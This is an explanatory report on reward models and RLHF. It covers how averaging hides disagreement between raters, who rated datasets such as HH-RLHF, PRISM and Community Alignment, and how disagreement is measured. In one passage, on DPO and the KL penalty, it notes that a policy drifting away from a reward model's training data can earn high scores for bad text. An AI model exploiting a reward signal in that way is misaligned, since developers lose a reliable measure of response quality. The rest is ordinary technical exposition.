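# Collecting feedback from diverse groups to build personalised and pluralistic reward models

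## What is a reward model, and why does it matter whose feedback trains it?

A reward model is trained on human judgements to take a prompt and a response and return a single number, which is higher for better responses. Developers of chat models use reward models in place of people because training a chat model takes far more judgements than anyone could pay for. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train the chat model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now combine it with many other techniques, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as the core around which post-training grew. Post-training is whatever developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict large amounts of text.

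The judgements used to train a reward model come from particular people, and people disagree about what makes an answer good. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group would like a reply that affirms their religious beliefs, and the other would like a secular reply. A standard reward model gives each reply one score, so it ranks the two replies the same way for everyone.

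### From comparisons to a trained chat model

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, from such a model. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's web page for trying out models. For each prompt, a model produced a candidate set, the responses that a rater (a person who judges model responses) sees and chooses among. InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, where a comparison is one judgement that response A is better than response B for a given prompt.

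The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a number. Training adjusts this copy until it tends to give higher scores to the responses raters chose than to the ones they didn't.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The chat model, which in this setting has the name "policy", produces responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The quantity that training maximises also contains a brake:

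average reward − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the developer chooses the size of β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for limiting this distance. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, so a policy that produces very different responses can earn high scores for bad text. The policy can also end up giving only a single high-scoring answer. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses.

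Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the explicit reward model. This works because the best policy for the objective above determines the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of any comparison. Training can therefore directly raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and the policy also serves as an implicit reward model. This saves a good deal of computation, but DPO relies on the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose, so flaws in either affect it too.

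### A formula with no rater in it

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is r(x, A) − r(x, B). A gap of 0.85 predicts that A wins 70% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible; in practice, training minimises the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the comparisons. Only gaps count. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself.

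The formula contains a prompt, two responses and a scoring function, but nothing that represents the person judging. A hundred raters who each choose A over B seven times in ten produce the same 70–30 split as a hundred raters of whom seventy always choose A and thirty always choose B. Both groups therefore lead to the same fitted gap of 0.85, and training pushes the policy towards A in either case. In the second group, this gives thirty people the response they like less every time.

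Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, and the rater's identity is the plainest case. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, put the complaint in statistical terms: RLHF fits the "average" preference and so treats variation between people as noise, when it is information. (The average is of a peculiar kind, akin to a Borda count, the voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others on average.)

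### How few people can stand behind a score

If a reward model's formula ignores who is judging, its scores reflect the preferences of whichever raters were chosen. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is a good example because researchers still use it heavily. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and *EnGRICH* (October 2026) includes it in a training mixture for reward models.

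Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built their dataset by having raters hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, a rater saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Raters could also mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, whether moderate or strong.

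Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in the dataset, from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt. The number of raters may be nearer 143, because Bai and colleagues report an anonymous survey of 115 general raters and separately list 28 "select" raters, who received the high-priority tasks. The exact number hardly matters, because roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. If that share holds for all 169,352 comparisons, those 20 people made close to 7,000 each on average. The project recruited mainly in the United States, after spot checks suggested that an international pool gave lower-quality data. In the survey, 82% of the general raters described themselves as white.

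Each record in the public version of HH-RLHF holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one, but nothing that identifies the rater. Researchers therefore can't use it to check whether older and younger raters chose differently, or to train a separate reward model for either group. Because each prompt has only one judgement, they also can't tell where a second rater would have disagreed. Such disagreement was probably common. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, though Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unusually hard. Later datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment keep each rater's choices separate.

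InstructGPT was trained on feedback from a similarly small group, about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed on about 73% of comparisons, more than Anthropic's raters did, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers on a test task, which removes some disagreement before data collection begins. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge these limits in a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?". Their answer includes the raters, the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They add that averaging may be the wrong response to disagreement, since raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mostly affects that group.

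*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions a developer has to make, including how many raters to hire, whether they should represent the wider population, whether to remove a rater who keeps giving unexpected answers, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Existing projects have made these decisions very differently.

A narrow group of raters must do more harm on some prompts than on others. Twenty careful people may be enough to judge whether a summary leaves out an article's main point, but they are a poor guide to how a chatbot should talk to strangers about grief, religion or politics. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models against comparisons they had held back from training, and the predicted percentages for helpfulness were very accurate. But they add that the scores can forecast what users will prefer only if the raters represent those users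 well.

### Personalised and pluralistic reward models

There are two broad ways to account for people whose preferences an average leaves out. A personalised reward model gives a score that depends on the individual user, so r(x, A) becomes r(x, A, u), where u is the user. A pluralistic reward model, or set of reward models, represents the differing preferences in a population instead of averaging them. It might output the share of people who would prefer A, or keep a separate score for each of several groups.

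Pluralism and personalisation are easy to confuse because both start from the observation that people differ, and they often share data and methods. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) rightly insist on the difference in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose 70% of a population prefers answer A and 30% prefers B. A model that reports this split describes the population perfectly, but for a member with no history of ratings it can do no better than guess A, which will be wrong for three people in ten. Another model might learn from a user's past ratings that this person always wants B, and predict every one of their choices, without containing any information about how many others share that preference.

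A test of personalisation covers only the users who supplied enough ratings, and there is no reason to expect those users to resemble everyone else. Accurate predictions for them may therefore not give an accurate picture of the whole population, as accurate predictions for every member would.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as part of pluralism rather than separate from it, because personalisation steers a model towards one user's values. This is reasonable as a description of the method, since conditioning a model on a person looks much like conditioning it on a culture. But the two need different evidence, because a high score for predicting individuals is not evidence that a model represents a society.

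### Three kinds of pluralism, and whose views count

"Representing" a population's disagreement can mean several things. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

- **Overton pluralism** aims to present the range of supported views. The chatbot sets out all three positions in its answer.
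- **Steerable pluralism** aims to follow a specified perspective. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the chatbot reasons consistently from that priority.
- **Distributional pluralism** aims to match how common each view is. Over many askings, the chatbot favours broad expansion half the time, exemptions 30% of the time and the status quo 20% of the time.

A model can succeed at one of these kinds of pluralism and fail at the others, and each has its own weakness. Overton pluralism (named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable) requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance. For steering, someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead to stereotyped answers.

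Distributional pluralism is the strangest goal for an assistant, since it reproduces harmful views in proportion to their popularity. Rafailov and colleagues, writing about a different problem, give probably the clearest counterexample. If half the public believes a misconception, nobody wants a chatbot to assert it in half of its answers. The goal makes more sense when a model is used to represent a population, as when a researcher pilots a survey.

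Choosing an aim doesn't settle whose preferences to use as the reference. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate decision, and distinguish between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as an age group. In their invented example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' results predicts the overall figure of 50% exactly, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A claim that a model matches public opinion is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which population is meant and at what level the match was checked.

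Research has covered the combinations of aim and human reference unevenly. Among 70 works available by mid-October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found 29 that state both an aim and a human reference grounded in real data. Most pursue steerable or distributional pluralism for particular countries or subgroups. Only four pursue Overton pluralism, and all four treat a population as a whole, which may be the population of a single country. They found none that compares how well a model covers the range of views in different countries or subgroups.

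## How is feedback collected from people of different backgrounds?

A reward model can represent people's differences only if researchers collect judgements from people who differ and keep those judgements separate. Collecting them is a lot like running a survey. Researchers have to decide whom to recruit, who writes the prompts, which responses raters see and what scale they use. They also have to decide how many people judge each item, how many judgements each person gives, what to record about the raters and how much to pay them.

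Two public datasets illustrate most of these decisions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large collection to link ratings of chatbot answers to detailed profiles of the raters. Zhang and colleagues at Meta collected Community Alignment in 2025 in response to a weakness they found in PRISM and in ordinary ways of collecting preferences.

### Whom to recruit

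Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, a paper on disagreement between raters, recommend recruiting raters the way survey researchers do, by defining the target population, setting quotas for the groups within it, and using several channels to reach people whom any one channel would miss. They also point out that the developers of major models have published almost nothing about their raters since 2022, so outsiders can't check whether any of them do this.

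Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Prolific could match samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity only in the United Kingdom and the United States, so the researchers recruited 300 people from each. For the rest of the world they set up 33 separate country studies with quotas, because Prolific's other members live mostly in Europe and North America and would otherwise have left few places for people from elsewhere. They ended up with 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38.

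PRISM's sample is broad by the standards of the field, but its coverage within regions is uneven. Israel accounts for 94% of the participants grouped under "Middle East". All raters had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text in PRISM is in English.

Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the users of generative AI in five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) on age, gender, ethnicity and education. They hired raters through a data-labelling company, which could usually invite the right mix of people, but too few people from some groups did the work. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help over live video calls. In India, 69% of the raters were men. The team recruited again for the underrepresented groups, then used an algorithm designed for choosing members of citizens' assemblies to select 2,215 raters who roughly matched the targets on age,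 gender and ethnicity.

They gave up on balancing this subset by education, and 74% of its Indian raters have completed post-secondary education. One likely reason is that every rater needed some English, since the instructions were in English and the staff who checked raters' written explanations had to be able to read them. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages, but the raters who made them also know English.

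For a one-off survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, the polling company YouGov did supply samples that were also matched on education and region. That survey had 20 multiple-choice questions, while the raters for Community Alignment were trained and then held many conversations. The people who are hardest to recruit are probably also more likely to drop out of long tasks.

Weighting can correct some imbalance in a sample after the feedback is collected. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 chat models by 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then adjusted the results to match census figures. If a group makes up 5% of the raters but 10% of the population, its judgements count double. This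 works only if the group's members in the sample resemble the rest of the group, and weighting cannot represent a group with no members in the sample.

### Who writes the prompts, and on what scale raters judge

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. These instructions strongly affected the topics people chose. They asked about recipes and travel when they could talk about anything, and discussed abortion, religion, job hunting or the Israel–Palestine conflict in the other conversations.

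Letting people write their own prompts shows what they want to talk about, but it makes their ratings harder to compare. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, suppose men ask about aliens more often than women do, and one model answers those questions badly. Men will then give that model lower scores, even if men and women have identical tastes. In PRISM, background predicted topics to some extent. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But people of different backgrounds mostly asked about the same topics. Among 14 people who asked whether God exists, for example, seven were religious and seven were not.

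Each opening prompt in PRISM went to up to four models from a pool of 21. The rater placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that raters wouldn't anchor on earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at each later turn. PRISM contains 68,371 scores from 8,011 conversations.

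They chose a slider because scores can be converted into a ranking but also show how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, which can't be recovered from a ranking. A rater who scores two responses 90 and 85 ranks them the same way as a rater who scores them 90 and 10, though the second has a much stronger preference. But scores are noisier, because placing a response on a scale takes more thought than picking the better of two, and one person's 70 may be another's 50.

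Most other projects ask raters to choose between responses or models. In Community Alignment, raters pick the best of four responses. HUMAINE's raters talked to two models at once for at least three turns, then answered five questions about which was better, with ties allowed. Only 10% chose a tie when asked which model was better overall, but 65% did when asked about trust, ethics and safety, probably because most conversations about everyday subjects give people no reason to distrust either model. If HUMAINE had not allowed ties, many of those raters would have picked at random, and a reward model can't distinguish random picks from preferences.

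Xu and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of feedback, partly because side-by-side choices tend to favour the more assertive response. Written comments also help. PRISM's raters wrote one at the end of each conversation, with an average length of 29 words. Community Alignment's raters explained their individual choices in 44% of the comparisons, which makes it easier to connect a reason to the response it concerns.

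### How much the choice of raters matters

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test whether a different set of raters would have favoured different models. They ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others in raters' scores, then recalculated the ranking for parts of the sample. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

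Some of this movement may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the top ten models were nearly tied, and which one led depended heavily on who was in the group. About 900 raters cover all the regions outside the two census samples, including Africa and Asia, so the rankings for those two continents can't be very precise.

HUMAINE is a more reliable test because each of its 22 groups supplied at least 1,848 comparisons. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

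A changed ranking does not necessarily leave anyone worse off, so Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing a model for everybody. They drew a group of raters at random, used the group's average scores to choose its favourite model, and checked how other people had rated that model. They repeated this many times for groups of different sizes and kinds.

In the US data, larger groups of raters chose better models than smaller groups did. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that served the whole population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from everyone. Models chosen by groups of 100 white raters did better than a mixed group's choices on the population average but worse among people who were not white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

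No model pleased everyone. The most popular model among US participants was the first choice of 45% of those who saw it alongside three others drawn at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Its share could only be lower if people compared it with all 20 rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one model to satisfy a whole population. They are probably right, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for this because the quality of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt, so even a person whose tastes never changed would not pick the same model every time.

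These results are also based on short answers from 2023 models. The researchers instructed the models to stay within 50 words, to reduce the raters' workload and keep length from influencing them. The models mostly exceeded this limit, with an average response of 89 words.

### Which responses raters see

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Someone who would like a religious reply to news of a loss can't express that preference if all four responses are secular. Developers usually generate the responses by sampling one model several times, with some randomness in the choice of each word, or by sampling several models. Zhang and colleagues suspected that both methods give raters four versions of much the same answer.

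The YouGov survey came first. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses. Three were hand-picked to express different values, one from each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, Meta's open model.

Most of the response sets used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, which covers individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. People's choices varied widely on both scales within every country but were similar across the five countries,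 so recruiting from several countries does not by itself guarantee a variety of views.

Next, the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which values each answer expressed. Its verdicts agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost entirely secular-rational and self-expressive, a range that took in only 41% of people's scores. (In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.)

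The 41% figure excludes every occasion on which a person chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers left these choices out because the default answer usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked responses, which gave one set of values two of the four options. The figure therefore describes people's leanings only when they picked something else, and ordinary model answers clearly please far more than 41% of people. With the default answers included, the scores shift towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in each country still lean towards survival values.

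The result for candidate sets is worse. When the researchers sampled four responses in the ordinary way, only 15% of sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Sampling more responses would be a hard way to fix this. If each response has the same independent chance p of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so 15% corresponds to a p of about 4%. A rater would then have to read about 23 responses for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

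Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to appear. Instead of using a more elaborate method, they gave one model the instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, it can make each differ from the ones before. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%.

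To see whether this helps a model learn, they took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of training data. One had four ordinary samples from Llama for each prompt, another had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the last had negatively correlated samples from Llama. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge chose the response in every set that best expressed it. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices and had the judge compare the results with the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the rates for the smaller of two Llama models after direct preference optimisation:

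| Value to be learned | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses and a reinforcement learning method gave similar results. With negatively correlated samples, most win rates after fine-tuning were between about 70% and 90%, although the larger model reached only 55–64% for secular-rational values. Adding 20 more models to the pool helped much less than asking one model for variety. This makes sense because training can't teach a model about values from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses if both express the same values.

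These experiments used no human preferences, since the same model judge labelled the training data and scored the results. That is a fair way to compare candidate sets. If a model can't learn even the judge's own consistent preferences from ordinary samples, it would hardly do better with human preferences along the same lines. It is weaker evidence that people would recognise the retrained models as traditional, or like them, because a model can also learn the judge's quirks. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure of ordinary samples better established than the success of their remedy, which they tested on only these two scales.

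The method also relies on one model to produce diverse responses. Llama wrote every response in Community Alignment, so a point of view that it can't represent well, or can only caricature, will be missing or distorted however many people take part.

### Many raters per prompt, or many prompts per rater

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. Zhang and colleagues count each choice among four responses as one comparison. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the responses are negatively correlated samples and the fourth is Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four are negatively correlated samples.

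How to divide such a large number of judgements is a decision in itself, because the budget fixes the total:

number of raters × judgements per rater = number of prompts × raters per prompt

Having many people rate the same prompt shows how much they disagree. In the YouGov survey, 3,000 people in each country rated 20 prompts each from a pool of 60, so a typical prompt had about 1,000 raters per country, enough to estimate the share who prefer a response to within about three percentage points. If there were only ten raters and seven preferred response A, the share in the population could plausibly be anything from 40% to 90%. PRISM, like HH-RLHF, has a single rater per prompt, so it shows disagreement directly only where several people happened to ask the same thing.

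Learning one person's tastes takes many judgements from that person, preferably on varied prompts. A project can collect detailed data on both people and prompts by having everyone judge everything, but it can then include only a few people or a few prompts, and the data will reveal little about any others.

In Community Alignment, raters started with prompts that many others also judged, then wrote their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a first for a general preference dataset. DICES, an earlier dataset with many raters per conversation, covers only safety. The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with six and 19 in PRISM.

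The shared prompts leave out subjects on which people are likely to disagree most. The researchers generated these prompts with Llama and told it to avoid politics, mental health, hate speech and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but then usually nobody else judged the same responses.

It isn't clear how much feedback is worth collecting from each person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's raters back after two years, and 530 of them tried models trained on the old ratings. A model adapted to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's ratings. People may be more alike than supporters of personalisation assume, or 19 comparisons per person may be too few to learn from.

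Researchers who want to preserve disagreement also need a way to detect careless ratings, which can look like unusual preferences. Zhang and colleagues gave raters ten training tasks and mixed in tests with only one sensible answer. In one test, the responses to a request for a school science essay were an essay, a recipe, a joke and a response about booking a cruise. They removed more than 350 people who failed these or other checks. Such tests catch inattention without penalising unusual opinions. By contrast, OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with its researchers.

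Another check is to repeat a question and see whether the person gives the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, included 75 repeats among its 1,047 judgements. If people often contradict their earlier answers, no reward model can be expected to predict their answers much better than those earlier answers do.

### What to record about raters, and what to pay them

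PRISM participants filled in a long survey before talking to a model. They reported their age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and experience with chatbots, described their values in their own words, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. They also rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, but opinions varied widely on whether a model should reflect the user's values.

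These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing one response over another. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations or the task design may explain this. Whatever the cause, the weak correlation is a reason for caution about personalising a model from a questionnaire alone.

Detailed profiles let researchers study groups and invite people back, but they also create a privacy risk. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. The researchers replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and prohibited attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that someone might still identify a participant.

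The raters for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a summary of their background, tastes and recent queries, which they could edit before the study began. Their full chat histories stayed off the researchers' servers. The summary describes a person in more detail than a form does, but the method only works for people who already use ChatGPT enough to produce one. The project kept judgements from just 87 raters.

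The French government's compar:IA, a public website that collects preferences, is at the other extreme. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that visitors need no account and give no personal details, because the team wanted as few obstacles as possible. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, which exceeds the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. But as with HH-RLHF, nobody can break the votes down by group, or even tell which votes came from the same person, so the data is a poor basis for personalised reward models.

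Raters' pay varies widely between studies. PRISM and HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, PRISM-X £12 and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* $14. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on the rater's country and education. PRISM's sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, so paying its 1,500 raters cost roughly £16,000, or about 23 pence per score. A university team could afford to collect feedback from a varied group at that price.

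compar:IA pays nothing. Termignon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people take part out of genuine interest instead of for the money. Volunteers aren't a cross-section of the public either, though. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for almost a third of its topics.

### Collecting feedback in more languages

compar:IA exists because so little preference data is available in French. About 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used collection of real chats. Since November 2025 the team has adapted the site for other languages, with Danish first in line for its own dataset. Developers can't use all of the data freely. For answers from proprietary models and some open ones, the licence allows analysis and evaluation but not training.

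Community Alignment added Italian, Portuguese and Hindi as well as French, and identified only one earlier open-access multilingual dataset of human preferences, which is mostly in English and Spanish. All of these languages have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, except Danish, which is the national language of a wealthy country. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) notes that many languages still have too little human preference data to align models with their speakers.

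Feedback can also be generated. *PLURAL* (2026) contains about 500,000 synthetic comparisons built from a survey of people's values. Models can also simulate raters, but PRISM-X gives reason to doubt how well. When GPT-4o simulated each of the 530 participants from their profiles, it reproduced their overall ranking of the models. But on individual judgements, it agreed with participants much less consistently than they agreed with themselves, and the simulated raters were much more alike than the real ones.

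A model judge may be an even worse substitute for human raters in languages it handles less well. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and native speakers of ten African languages score the same 100 answers. The speakers generally gave higher scores, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and the scores differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in some of the other languages. The scores were closest on coherence and naturalness, which take the least knowledge of how people teach and use the language to judge.

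## When raters disagree, is the cause their background, their personal taste or error?

Suppose ten people compare two answers to a question about disciplining a pet, and six prefer answer A while four prefer B. The split might reflect background, if people from different countries or generations think differently about animals. It might also reflect personal taste, since people who share a background can still differ over how long an answer should be. The question might be ambiguous, with each answer suiting a different reading. Or some raters might have misread an answer, or picked one without a real preference.

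A developer should respond differently to each cause. It makes sense to fit a reward model to a group whose members share a preference, or to a person whose tastes are stable. If raters disagree because a question is ambiguous, the model should ask the user what they meant. Developers need to remove mistakes or average them out, because a personalised reward model trained on them will favour answers that suit a preference the person doesn't have.

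### Telling the causes apart

Statisticians often treat a rater's score as a sum:

score = prompt average + group effect + personal effect + personal reaction to this prompt + error

The group effect is how far a group's scores lie above or below everyone else's. The personal effect is how far one member's scores differ from the rest of the group's, since some people are harsher judges. Estimating these effects requires several raters per prompt and many prompts per rater. Real opinions about a particular answer are the hardest to separate from error, because if someone scores the answer only once, an unusual score could be either. The obvious way to find out is to have the same person score it again.

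Raters' written reasons help identify ambiguity. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two raters who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label, so most of the variation in labels came from differences in reasoning.

Raters' reasons can also reveal a problem that repeated questions miss. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that both may answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste. The remedy is clearer instructions, because the raters are answering different questions.

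### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of why raters disagree about ordinary chat responses. It used two datasets whose creators had published only combined judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5.

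The researchers counted preferences as diverging when raters favoured different responses, but left out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
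|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
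| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one pair, the prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the prompt was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL (database software) server. One response described the software and the other imitated its command line, and both are fair readings of the request.

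Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that taste or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues, describing the same finding, say that fewer than 25% were pure error.

This is good evidence that the responses usually differed in ways that raters could reasonably disagree about. It is weaker evidence that the raters' preferences were stable, because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses. If careless raters split over a long answer and a short one, the pair would still count as a disagreement about length. Carelessness is unlikely to explain every disagreement, though, because in 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that the researchers set aside for testing, raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

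### How much background predicts

A developer who knows that people disagree about length can't conclude from that whether older people, for example, prefer long answers. Most evidence on how raters' backgrounds affect their judgements comes from ratings of safety and offensive language, where there is more reason to expect an effect.

DICES is a chatbot-safety dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 990 conversations, 160 raters and about 66 ratings per conversation. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used a version with 123 ratings per conversation, from raters with 48 combinations of demographic traits. These raters agreed little (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their demographics only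 weakly predicted their ratings. The same paper found a strong effect of age in a larger dataset of toxic comments.

In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built DIVE to study combinations of traits more carefully. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities, and kept 637 raters after attention checks. Each rater judged the harmfulness of about 50 images from a set of 1,000, which people had produced by trying to get unsafe output from image generators. Raters from at least 20 of the groups judged each image. The researchers favoured images that trained safety raters had already disagreed about, so DIVE shows more disagreement than a random set of images would.

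Agreement in DIVE was also 0.24, and background predicted part of the disagreement. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Black raters scored images higher than white raters with probability 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. For the youngest and oldest raters, the probability was 0.503. The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful others would find an image.

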